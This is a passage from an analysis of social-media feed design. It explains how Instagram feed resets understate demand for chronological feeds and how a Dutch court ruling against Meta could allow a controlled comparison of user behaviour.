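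Resets can make demand for the chronological feed look much smaller than it is. If our cook opens Instagram ten times a day and the feed resets at each visit, she has to choose the chronological feed 3,650 times a year instead of once. Suppose she always wants it but bothers to switch on only one visit in five. She would be logged as using the profiled feed on 80% of her visits, and Meta could take this as evidence that she mostly prefers it.

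There also appears to be no study of whether people searched more, posted more or spent less time on an app after any of these laws took effect. National totals would barely show such a change. If 5% of users chose a chronological feed and each spent 21% less time on the app, the reduction implied by the 2020 Facebook experiment, total time would fall by only about 1%. Comparing people who switch with people who don't would also be misleading, because those who switch may already be more inclined to search or to limit their use.

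The Dutch ruling created a better opportunity to measure the effects of a design change. When Meta changed its apps in January 2026, it kept the old design for about 4% of users until at least mid-March while it dealt with technical problems. Neither Fabbri nor the court says whether Meta picked those users at random. If it did, they would form a control group for about ten weeks, and Meta could compare how often each group chose the unprofiled feed and how much its members searched, posted and watched. Otherwise, researchers with access to the data could compare Dutch users with those in Belgium, where the court's order didn't apply.
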